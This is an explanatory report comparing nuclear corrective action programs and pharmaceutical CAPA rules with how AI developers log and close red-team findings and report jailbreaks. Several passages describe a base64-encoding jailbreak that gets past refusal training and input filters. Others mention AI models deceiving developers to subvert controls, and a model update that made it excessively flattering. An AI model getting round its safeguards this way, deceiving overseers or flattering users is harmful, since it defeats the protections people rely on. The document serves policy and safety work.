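# Nuclear corrective action programs and pharmaceutical CAPA systems as models for closing AI test findings

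## What is a corrective action program, and what would it do with an AI test finding?

A corrective action program (CAP) is the system nuclear power plant staff use to record problems, judge how serious each one is, and track it until it is fixed. This wording is close to that of *Corrective Action Program*, a short public definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants. The problems range from a failed emergency pump to an error in a drawing. Makers of drugs and medical devices keep a similar system called CAPA (corrective and preventive action), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. US law requires companies in both industries to correct the deficiencies they find.

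Companies that develop AI models also search their own products for faults. One method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the weakness. AI developers share no equivalent discipline for closing findings, so what happens next depends on the company. Faults are not even consistently reported in a usable form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*, and judged the field decades behind its counterpart in software.

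The question is how much of nuclear and medical practice would help AI developers close their test findings. Some features might transfer unchanged, some might need changes, and some might not work for AI at all. It also isn't obvious that the original programs deserve copying, since one nuclear plant in Nebraska had a full set of procedures and still left the same pump failing for years.

### A pump fails its test

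In an invented example, a plant has an emergency pump that would send water to the steam generators if the normal supply failed. The pump is idle nearly all the time, so the staff run it to learn whether it works. According to Power Magazine's *ASME Operation and Maintenance Inservice Testing Program Ensures Nuclear Component Operational Readiness*, such tests are meant to catch wear and give some confidence that the part will keep working until the next test.

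Under the NRC's *Inservice Testing of Pumps and Valves* (1995), a procedure for the agency's inspectors, plant staff typically run a pump like this every three months. They measure its flow, pressure and vibration and compare the readings with reference values for that pump. If a reading falls in the "alert range", they must test twice as often. If it falls in the "required action range", they must declare the pump inoperable, though they may recalibrate the instruments and retest if they suspect a false reading. In the invented case, the vibration is well into the required action range. The agency's latest guidance on these tests is Hansing's *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025).

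A corrective action program handles problems in a standard order. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009), an industry draft, divides the work into reporting, classification, cause analysis, corrective action, follow-up and closure, and a search for trends. The institute wrote it for plants under construction, but their programs use much the same elements as those at operating plants.

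After the test, the technician files a condition report stating which pump she tested, what the reading was and what the limit is. She doesn't need permission, since the institute's draft says anyone on the project should have an easy way to report a condition they think needs correcting. She also tells the control room. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), which inspectors use to judge these programs, includes the criterion that staff promptly report faults in safety systems to the control room operators. The operators can then decide whether the equipment can still do its job and what precautions to take in the meantime.

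Next, screeners decide whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality, the NRC's legal term for a failure, defect, deviation or similar problem. A pump that fails its test plainly qualifies. They also decide whether the condition is significant, meaning that it could seriously affect safety or operability if nobody corrected it. The plant has to fix any adverse condition, but for a significant one it must also find the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and check afterwards that the action worked. Suppose the screeners call the pump failure significant because operators would need the pump in an emergency.

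Mechanics open the pump and find a worn bearing. An investigator traces the wear to the maintenance instruction, which names the wrong grease. Staff must then determine the extent of condition, the industry's term for how far the same fault exists in other equipment, so they check the plant's other pumps for worn bearings. Because the case is significant, they also look for the same cause elsewhere by searching for other instructions that name that grease.

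The mechanics fit a new bearing, an engineer rewrites the instruction, and the staff run the test again before the pump goes back into service. They also confirm the old reference values or set new ones, since a repaired pump may vibrate differently. The record stays open until closure, the formal decision that a problem needs no more work. In the institute's flowchart, a significant condition reaches closure only after two checks. First, someone confirms that the actions were carried out. Then the staff do an effectiveness review, after waiting long enough to see whether the actions stopped the problem. For this pump, that might mean four more quarterly tests with normal vibration. If the problem returns, the case goes back to management for further action.

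Trending means looking for patterns across many records. An analyst reading a year of reports might notice that two fans and a valve motor had also run hot after servicing. Each problem was too minor to investigate alone, but the mechanics had used the same grease on all the machines. The institute's list of warning signs includes similar deficiencies in several kinds of work, hints of a single root cause, and earlier corrective actions that seem to have made no difference.

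### Correction, corrective action and preventive action

The device industry has separate terms for fixes like the new bearing and fixes like the new instruction. In the FDA training talk *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, the agency's Joe Tartal explains the terms using a misspelling on a slide. Retyping the word is a correction because it removes the fault itself. If the speaker works out why misspellings get through and adds a spell-check to the routine for making slides, that is a corrective action because it removes the cause, so the fault does not recur. If a speaker sees another team's misspellings cause trouble with an audience and adopts a spell-check before making any such mistake, that is a preventive action.

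For the pump, fixing the bearing is the correction and rewriting the instruction is the corrective action. If staff at a second plant read about the failure and changed their own instruction while their pumps still ran smoothly, that would be preventive action. These definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* adopted ISO's current vocabulary in the agency's device rules on 2 February 2026.

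The nuclear industry uses "corrective action" more loosely than the FDA does. In the institute's draft, the term covers both fixing a condition and, where necessary, preventing a repeat. NRC inspectors call the measures that deal with a root cause "Corrective Actions to Preclude Repetition". The FDA's narrower definition is clearer, because under the looser one a plant can count a corrective action as complete when it has only replaced a part.

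An emergency feedwater pump at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska shut itself down shortly after operators started it for a monthly test, and in February 2010 the NRC sent a team to investigate. The team found that the pump had failed numerous times over many years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fort Calhoun Nuclear Plant Nebraska Failure of emergency equipment*. The owner had never found the cause, so it had never taken steps to prevent the next failure. The NRC identified four violations of its safety rules.

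A repair did not settle the matter at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland either. A backup pump failed a routine test there in May 2001, and the company repaired it. CNS Maryland's *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant Cited for Substantial Safety Violation* (2001) quotes the company as saying that any one of three pumps could have done the job alone, and that the quick reporting and correction showed its testing worked. The company had a point, since the test caught the fault before the pump was needed in an emergency. The NRC still cited the plant for improper maintenance of the pump and rated the violation "yellow", meaning of substantial importance.

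### What an AI test finding contains

The developer of a public AI model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, gives it standing instructions (the system prompt), and may run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a well-known one in which some models comply with a malicious request they would normally refuse once the user has encoded it in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

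A test finding is a recorded case, from red teaming or another test, of a model or its safeguards behaving unacceptably, whether or not anyone was harmed. Longpre and colleagues use "incident" only for real-world events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that would allow a breach. Most test findings are flaws in that sense, much like the failed pump, which nobody had yet needed.

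To be useful, the record must let someone else reproduce the failure. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, along with settings such as temperature and random seed. (Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are; the seed is the number that starts the random choices.) They also want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs, including the outputs of any filters. Developers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues also wanted reports to include the access channel, because people reach the same model through a website, a programming interface, or another company's product. Most of the reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

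An AI record also needs to include the number of tries, which a pump record can usually leave out. A prompt that produces a forbidden answer nine times in ten is a different problem from one that does so once in five hundred, but a single saved transcript looks the same in both cases.

### A jailbreak in the same system

In a hypothetical example of these stages, a model refuses to explain how to break into a water company's control system, but a red-teamer finds that it answers 7 times out of 20 when the request is encoded in base64. She files a report with the model version, settings, prompt, answers and count. A screener rates the finding serious because the answers would help a real attacker. Investigators suspect that the model learned to refuse mostly from examples in plain English, and that the input filter can't process encoded text. To find the extent of condition, they try other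 encodings, other languages and the company's other models. Blocking that one prompt is a correction, while training the model to refuse requests in many disguises, or decoding text before it reaches the filter, is an attempt at corrective action. If another developer hears of the case and strengthens its own filter before anyone gets past it, that is preventive action. The team reruns the attack and closes the record once the fix has held for a while. An analyst later searches for other findings in which a disguised request got past the same filter.

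The procedure up to this point needs little change to handle an AI test finding, but "failed" is harder to define for a model than for the pump. The pump's reference value and limit were written down before the test began, whereas the model has only a usage policy, and testers have to judge whether an answer breaks it. Longpre and colleagues even count breaches of implicit policies. Two careful people could disagree about whether a vague, half-wrong answer about control systems is a failure.

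Repeating the test is also harder with an AI model. Plant staff try to keep test conditions the same each time, so a pump that vibrates too much today will very probably do so tomorrow. The model, however, answers differently on each try. If it still failed to refuse one time in 20 after the fix, testers who tried 20 times would see only refusals about 36 percent of the time.

The cause of a model's behaviour may remain a guess even for the people who built it, whereas a mechanic can examine a worn bearing directly. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company could offer only a hypothesis, which was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused this in combination. Fixing one problem can also create another. Tartal warns device makers about this with the example of a spell-check that starts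 changing other words in a presentation. A familiar AI example is a model that has learned to refuse malicious requests and begins to refuse harmless ones.

The pump also has a serial number and may stay in the plant for decades, so a review a year later concerns the same machine. A developer may replace its model within months. The new model is trained differently and may have lost the weakness, kept it, or acquired a slightly different one. If the finding is recorded under the old version, someone could close it because that version is no longer in use, without trying the base64 prompt on the new one.

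## What does the law require once a problem is known?

Nuclear plant staff who replace a faulty pump and close its record without checking whether the new one has the same fault could be breaking Criterion XVI, a three-sentence federal rule. It is the sixteenth of 18 quality assurance requirements in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulations on licensing reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued it in 1970. Device makers and drug makers have their own, newer rules, which differ from Criterion XVI in what a company must do after fixing the immediate fault. Several new laws apply to AI developers, but most of the deadlines in them start only when something has gone wrong outside a test.

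### Nuclear plants

Criterion XVI first requires the company to set up measures to ensure that all conditions adverse to quality are "promptly identified and corrected". The measures have to work, so a plant can break the rule by having a poor system as well as by neglecting a pump. Since the company must identify faults as well as correct them, it also can't comply by avoiding tests that might reveal them. The rule gives no number of days for "promptly". Its examples of adverse conditions include failures, malfunctions and defective material, but the list is open-ended, so a wrong drawing can also count. Appendix B only covers work that affects safety-related functions, however, so the rule doesn't apply to every fault at a plant.

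For a significant condition, the company must also determine the cause and take corrective action "to preclude repetition". For the pump with the wrong grease, that means correcting the instruction as well as replacing the bearing. Taken literally, "preclude" means that a second failure from the same cause shows the company didn't comply the first time. Fort Calhoun's owner hadn't even found the cause. The criterion doesn't define "significant", so which conditions fall under this requirement depends largely on each plant's procedures.

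The company must document each significant condition, its cause and the action taken, and report all three to "appropriate levels of management". Through this internal report, people who can pay for a fix learn of the problem, and it becomes harder for them to claim later that nobody told them. Other rules cover reports to the NRC. Under Part 21, for example, companies must notify the agency of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

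The criterion doesn't mention closure, extent of condition or effectiveness reviews, which are all familiar parts of a corrective action program. A company would struggle to show that it had precluded a repeat without the last two. Other parts of Appendix B require some checking. Criterion I requires quality assurance staff to have enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule, to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions were carried out. Criterion XVIII requires audits by people with no direct responsibility for the area, followed by a second audit of deficient areas where necessary. Appendix B explicitly requires a check that a solution was carried out, but not the stronger check that it solved the problem.

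The NRC applies nearly identical wording to companies that store spent nuclear fuel, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corrective action*. Criterion XVI also covers suppliers through their contracts, because Criterion IV requires plant owners to include quality requirements in purchasing documents where necessary. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists dozens of inspections, mostly of suppliers, that led to notices under Criterion XVI. One was a 2023 inspection of ANSYS, which develops engineering software for nuclear facilities, so the NRC has already applied the rule to a software company. Energy Steel and Supply, a manufacturer in Michigan, is on the list for both November 2022 and August 2024.

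### Medical devices

Makers of drugs and devices must follow "current good manufacturing practice", the FDA's rules on how companies make and check their products. The agency issued the first version for devices in 1978. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), Congress extended the rules to cover design as well as production in 1990, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls. The CAPA section, 21 CFR 820.100, came with a rewrite that took effect in June 1997. The extension to design matters for the comparison with AI because a test finding usually points to a fault in how the developer built the model, and hardly ever to an error in copying a sound one.

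The old CAPA section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) required every manufacturer to have procedures for seven activities. The manufacturer had to analyze complaints, returned products, audit reports and other data for existing and potential causes of problems, using statistics where necessary to detect recurring ones. It had to investigate causes, identify actions that would correct the problem and prevent it from recurring, and verify or validate that those actions worked without adversely affecting the finished device. It also had to change its methods and procedures accordingly, inform the people directly responsible for quality, and send the relevant information to management for review. It had to document all of this work and its results.

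Unlike Criterion XVI, this section explicitly required device makers to verify that a corrective action was effective, and it had no separate tier for significant problems, so the requirement applied to small corrective actions as well as large ones.

On 2 February 2026 the FDA's new regulation replaced this text with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA considered the two sets of rules substantially similar and estimated net savings of about $532 million a year, since companies that sell abroad would no longer have to satisfy both separately. The FDA says on its page about the regulation that the US statute on drugs and devices prevails if the standard conflicts with it.

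The duties from the old CAPA section are now mainly in clauses 8.5.2 and 8.5.3 of the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO 13485:2016* (2016), India's adoption of the standard, contains the full wording. The clauses would apply, for example, to a company that makes insulin pumps and receives complaints about cracked battery covers.

Clause 8.5.2, on corrective action, requires the company to have a documented procedure for reviewing the complaints, determining the cause (say, a molding machine that runs too cool) and evaluating whether it must act to stop the cracks from recurring. If it must, it plans the action, documents it and carries it out. It then has to verify that the change doesn't harm the pump's safety, performance or regulatory compliance, and review whether the action was effective, which here means whether the covers stopped cracking. The company must do all this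 "without undue delay" and in proportion to the effects of the fault. The wording on delay was new in the 2016 edition, according to the *ISO 13485 Expert Commentary* from BSI, the British standards body.

Clause 8.5.3 covers preventive action. If the company has a second molding machine that is drifting toward the same low temperature, it must determine what to do before any covers crack. The steps are almost the same as for corrective action, except that the company reviews the effectiveness of a preventive action only "as appropriate". That seems reasonable, since it is hard to prove that an action prevented a problem that never occurred. Criterion XVI has no equivalent duty and covers only conditions that already exist.

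The new text changed very little about verification. The FDA stated that manufacturers must still verify or validate their corrective and preventive actions, as they did under the old rule. The standard is more explicit about the company's discretion, though. A manufacturer "evaluates the need" for action, so it can decide that a trivial fault needs only a correction.

The new regulation is also less explicit about independence. The old one required every formal design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. The FDA acknowledged that the new one drops this explicit requirement and lets manufacturers choose who takes part. Neither version requires an independent person to approve a completed corrective action.

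Device makers can also lawfully leave a fault uncorrected. Under clause 8.3.2, a company can accept a product that fails its requirements "under concession", provided that it justifies the decision, obtains approval and meets the applicable regulations. It must also record who authorized the concession. AI developers also release models with known weaknesses, but nothing comparable requires them to record who accepted each one.

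### Drugs

The binding rule for drugs is 21 CFR 211.192, which dates from September 1978, according to the source note in *Production record review* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The current online text of *Production record review* requires a company's quality control unit to review and approve a batch's production records before the company releases it. If the unit finds an unexplained discrepancy, or the batch fails a specification, the company must investigate thoroughly, even if it has already shipped the drug. For example, a discrepancy can be a batch that yields more tablets than the company's own limits allow.

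The company must extend its investigation to other batches and other drugs that may have been associated with the problem. Of the three rules, only the drug rule requires this search for the extent of condition outright. The company must then write up the investigation, including its conclusions and "followup".

The section ends without mentioning corrective action. A company that investigated a bad batch thoroughly but changed nothing might seem to comply with this section, but in practice it would soon be in trouble under other manufacturing rules, because it would keep making drugs that fail their specifications.

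The term "CAPA" comes into drug manufacturing through a guidance document, ICH Q10. ICH is an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines. It endorsed Q10 in 2008, and the FDA adopted it as *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009). Q10 describes a quality system made up of monitoring, CAPA, change management and management review. The system covers a drug from development until the company discontinues it, including stages that manufacturing rules don't explicitly address. The CAPA section recommends a structured search for the root cause, with more effort where the risk is greater.

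Rule 211.192 is binding, while Q10 is only guidance. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means recommended, and that anything in Q10 beyond existing manufacturing requirements is optional. A company can use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

### Penalties

The NRC can issue a notice of violation, fine a plant's owner, or order changes to the plant's license, and in the most serious cases it can revoke the license. Suppliers without a license usually receive a notice of nonconformance.

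The FDA prefers that companies fix problems voluntarily. *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), its manual for device inspections, gives a company 15 business days after an inspection to submit its corrections and plans. If serious violations remain, the agency's main tool is a warning letter. It can also detain or seize products, order a recall in the most dangerous cases, seek an injunction, or recommend prosecution. Fines for breaking the quality rules apply only if the breach was significant or knowing, or created a risk to public health. The FDA can also withhold approval of a company's new high-risk device until the company resolves serious deficiencies, which often takes another inspection.

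The same manual has a policy for companies that fix their problems after a warning and then let them return. The FDA can ask such a company to have an outside expert certify each year, for up to two years, that the expert has audited its whole quality system. The chief executive must certify that he or she has personally reviewed the expert's report and that the company has made every correction in it.

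A drug made under poor manufacturing practice legally counts as "adulterated", even if the tablets themselves are fine. The FDA can then respond with warning letters, seizures, injunctions and prosecutions.

Companies have often broken these rules. In fiscal year 2011, the FDA cited 211.192 more than any other provision in warning letters to drug makers, for the fourth time according to ECA Academy's *Production Record Review*. Among device makers, CAPA was consistently the most cited requirement under the old regulation, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026). CAPA's ranking partly reflects where inspectors looked, since they were required to review it in both short and full routine inspections.

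### What AI developers owe after a failed test

The EU, California and New York do not require AI developers to keep tracking a test finding until someone has verified the fix. Nearly all the deadlines in their laws apply to incidents rather than test findings. The table also includes ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI.

| Law, code or standard | After a test finding | After an incident | Largest penalty |
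|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Document the testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Decide whether the systemic risk is acceptable; if not, act and reassess | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that | None of its own |
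| California's SB 53 | Follow the company's own published framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | If the finding breaks a requirement: correct it, consider its cause, review any corrective action | The same | None; the company could lose its certificate |

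The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must therefore red-team their models and respond in some way to what they find. But their duty is to mitigate systemic risks, which are much broader than individual findings. If a model explains how to attack a water company when the request is encoded in base64, the developer must consider whether this makes serious cyberattacks more likely overall. If it concludes that the systemic risk is still low, Article 55 does not require it to find the cause of that jailbreak or prove that it no longer works.

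The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if it meets them. If a model falls short, they must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and then assess the risk again. The safeguards must be robust enough to withstand jailbreaking. Because developers repeat this process for the risk as a whole, an individual finding could remain unfixed at the end.

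The code's rules for serious incidents look much more like a corrective action program. The developer must report the root cause, its response, and any related pattern of near misses, and must keep sending updates until it has resolved the incident. If an attacker used the base64 trick to cause serious and irreversible disruption to a water supply, the developer would have to send the EU's AI Office a first report within two days. If a red-teamer had found the same trick a month earlier, the developer would not have had to report that individual finding.

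Under Article 20 of the AI Act, "Corrective actions", a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A failed test could trigger this duty even if the system has caused no harm, much as a failed pump test triggers Criterion XVI. But "high-risk" refers to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, so the article doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot as such.

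California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards based on the results, and review whether the safeguards are adequate before release. They must also follow their framework, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. The law doesn't require them to keep every serious finding open until an independent team has retested the fix, but the state could enforce that promise if a developer made it in its framework.

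Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but only if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". There is a decent argument for this exception, because developers might test less if they had to report to the state every time a test elicited such deception. The FDA long declined to read device makers' internal audit reports for a similar reason, though King & Spalding report that it dropped this policy with the 2026 regulation. The argument is weaker against a duty to report findings within the company. Criterion XVI requires a report to the company's own management, and a similar rule for AI would not expose a red team's work to outsiders.

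California gives employees one way to follow what happens to a concern. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Whoever reports the concern receives monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, and the company's officers and directors generally see the reports every quarter. A red-teamer could use this channel for a grave enough finding, but she would have a legal right to updates only if she reported it as a whistleblower.

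New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows the California law closely but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It adds no duty to close test findings.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the closest of these texts to the rules for devices. Clause 10.2 applies to any "nonconformity" (a failure to meet a requirement). The organization must control and correct the problem and deal with the consequences. It must also determine the cause and look for similar problems elsewhere to decide whether to act on the cause. It must then take any action needed, review whether any corrective action was effective, and keep records of the problem, the actions and the results. A developer that applied this clause to every test finding would have most of a CAPA system.

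However, developers choose whether to adopt the standard, and they set many of the requirements against which they judge their models. One company might require its model to refuse requests for help with attacking water systems at least 99 percent of the time. If the model then complied in 7 tries out of 20, the company would have a nonconformity and have to follow clause 10.2. A company with only a general aim of making its models safe could treat the same result as useful information for the next version, and an auditor would have trouble showing that it had broken any requirement.

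In early December 2026, the three major federal proposals on frontier AI were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The article mentions no duty to track findings until they are verified as closed, but a regulator that can block a model could demand evidence of a fix before allowing the model, as the FDA can before it approves a new high-risk device.

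## Which problems get logged, and by whom?

Nuclear plants ask their staff to report nearly everything that looks wrong, because a plant can't correct a problem that nobody has recorded. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023), a typical American plant may receive 10,000 or more reports a year, on anything from a cracked sidewalk to potentially unsafe operating conditions. Drug and device makers collect reports of problems through several channels and send only some of those reports to CAPA. AI developers also have several channels, but many of these exclude jailbreaks, and some companies give outsiders no way to report flaws.

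### Condition reports at nuclear plants

The NRC expects plants to have a "low threshold" for reporting. A worker who finds oil under a pump should file a condition report without first working out whether the leak matters. She may not know what the pump does in an emergency, or that two other people reported oil in the same room last month, but the screeners can look up both.

Nearly all the reports turn out to be minor. The Electric Power Research Institute's guide *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes a utility that rated fewer than 1 percent of about 410,000 reports as significant. A plant at another utility spent about $1.01 million a year screening about 9,000 reports, or $112 each. Five or six people met four times a week to screen them, with input from 20 to 30 others. If 1 percent of that plant's reports were also significant, it spent about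 $11,000 to find each one, which is still less than the cost of an emergency pump failing when operators need it.

Nuclear plant employees are allowed to report problems and have a duty to do so. *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report*, which describes software from Idaho National Laboratory, refers to their "opportunity and responsibility" to identify issues. NRC inspectors ask whether anyone on site, including contractors and security officers, can file a report, and whether a supervisor has to approve it. If approval is required, they ask whether this affects what people report.

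Supervisors often have some role in reporting problems. In the process EPRI describes, the employee's immediate manager checks a submitted report for quality, accuracy and severity. A manager who disagrees with a report after it is submitted has to do so on the record, but if the employee needs approval before filing, a refusal may leave no trace.

### Whether staff are willing to report

A department that reports very few problems might be well run, or its staff might be keeping problems to themselves. The NRC's guidance treats a lack of self-reported issues in one part of a plant as a possible sign that its threshold for reporting is too high. Inspectors can check by comparing the problems they find with those in the plant's records. It counts against the plant if staff repeatedly knew about adverse conditions and didn't record them. Inspectors also ask about informal ways of dealing with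 problems. If a mechanic tightens the same bolt every month without recording it, analysts can't see that the problem keeps recurring.

The NRC also checks whether people are afraid to report problems. Its inspectors interview staff, mostly non-supervisors, along with contractors who have worked at the site for at least six months. They ask whether anyone has suffered for raising a safety issue and how managers react when a concern threatens the schedule. Any focus group includes only people at the same supervisory level, so nobody has to speak in front of a boss. The NRC also expects plants to give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, independent of their own managers.

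Besides retaliation, the NRC lists other deterrents to reporting. Overworked staff may avoid reports that would create more work, and people may stop reporting if nobody properly fixed the last problem they raised. The NCNR, a federal research center with a reactor in Maryland, had this trouble when it was ordered to rebuild its corrective action program after an incident in February 2021. In slides for other research reactors, it admitted that its workforce had learned from the old program's failure to see reporting as a paperwork exercise at best (NCNR, 2023). New software and a lower reporting threshold wouldn't have changed that by themselves.

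Staff can also take safety allegations directly to the NRC, which compares the number for each plant with the industry average. A sudden rise to at least double the average can count as a warning sign, presumably because people who trust their own company's system have less reason to bypass it. By these measures, the most worrying plant would have few internal reports and many allegations to the NRC.

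### Separate streams at drug and device makers

The insulin pump company with the cracked battery covers could find signs of the same fault in four places. Customers complain about cracks, factory inspectors reject cracked covers, repair technicians replace them, and an internal auditor notices that nobody has calibrated the molding machine. ISO 13485 requires the company to deal with each of these, but under different procedures and without necessarily opening a CAPA every time. The standard also requires the company to analyze data from these sources, and whoever does so should notice that the records all concern the same part.

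Drug makers log problems from similar sources. The ICH Q10 guidance lists deviations, failed laboratory tests, complaints from pharmacists and patients, gaps found by auditors, recalls, rejected products, regulatory inspections and trends in production data as possible sources of CAPA work. A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or limit, such as a mixer that ran for too long.

A pharmaceutical company normally investigates before it decides whether to open a CAPA. A tablet may fail its strength test because the batch is bad or because the analyst diluted the sample wrongly. If the analyst made a one-off mistake, the laboratory can document it and repeat the test. If the investigation traces the result to the mixer, the company has a production problem and probably needs a CAPA.

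US drug rules allow a company to decide that a complaint needs no investigation, but it must record the reason and the name of the person who decided. ISO 13485 similarly requires device makers to document their justification. Keeping this record takes very little effort and lets someone check later whether the company was right not to investigate.

Separate streams keep the CAPA list short, so investigators have time to do each case properly. The specialists who handle complaints also know how to question a customer, which a factory inspector may not. But four departments can each log a few cracked covers and reasonably decide that the problem is minor. With a single intake, one group of screeners sees all four reports, though it also has to read trivial ones, such as a report about a sidewalk.

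Even nuclear plants don't track all their problems in one place. When NRC inspectors look for trends, they look beyond the corrective action program to departmental problem lists, lists of repeated maintenance, and the workarounds operators use to cope with faulty equipment. Plants wouldn't have these extra lists if every problem went into the main program and stayed visible there.

### How AI findings arrive

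AI developers, like drug makers, receive findings from many sources. Their own red teams find some failures, contracted testers find others before release, and automated tests find more by sending a model thousands of prompts. Users complain or click a thumbs-down button, and outside researchers report flaws, sometimes through a bug bounty, which pays for such reports. The quality of these findings varies a lot. An internal tester can record the exact model version and every setting, while a thumbs-down may show only that somebody disliked an answer.

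Contracted testers have better access than most outsiders, but they can't count on developers to act on their findings. FAR.AI, a nonprofit run by Adam Gleave, tests models for many developers before release. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

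Most of the public evidence concerns reports from people who have no contract with the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Companies accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, 90 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for jailbreaks and 17 percent for false statements by the model. Yet most of the public incidents in the study concerned harmful or unsafe content. The sample includes makers of AI applications and data tools as well as the leading model developers, so these figures don't describe the largest companies in particular.

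Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, covering forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as from security agencies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI, had 53. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that some of these channels existed.

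The same team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Researchers also complained about filling in several overlapping forms when one flaw affected several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, so a company may never hear of a flaw that a researcher reported only to its rival.

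FLARE-AI is a free tool for reporting any flaw, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions follow. They must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. If the case involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and takes no report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise it produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, databases and security agencies should receive it.

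FLARE-AI is much like condition reporting, since it accepts nearly everything and requires little information at the start. But by default it stores no reports, so after it delivers a finding to a developer, it can't show whether anyone has fixed the problem. It also isn't clear yet that it will increase reporting, because the early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found.

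### Jailbreaks that developers won't take

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both use bug bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

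Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons instructions could get people killed before the developer fixes it. It is harder to see why a researcher should need permission to mention a flaw that no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it unclear whether someone who signs may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic also runs an unpaid program with softer terms, for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit to it without an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

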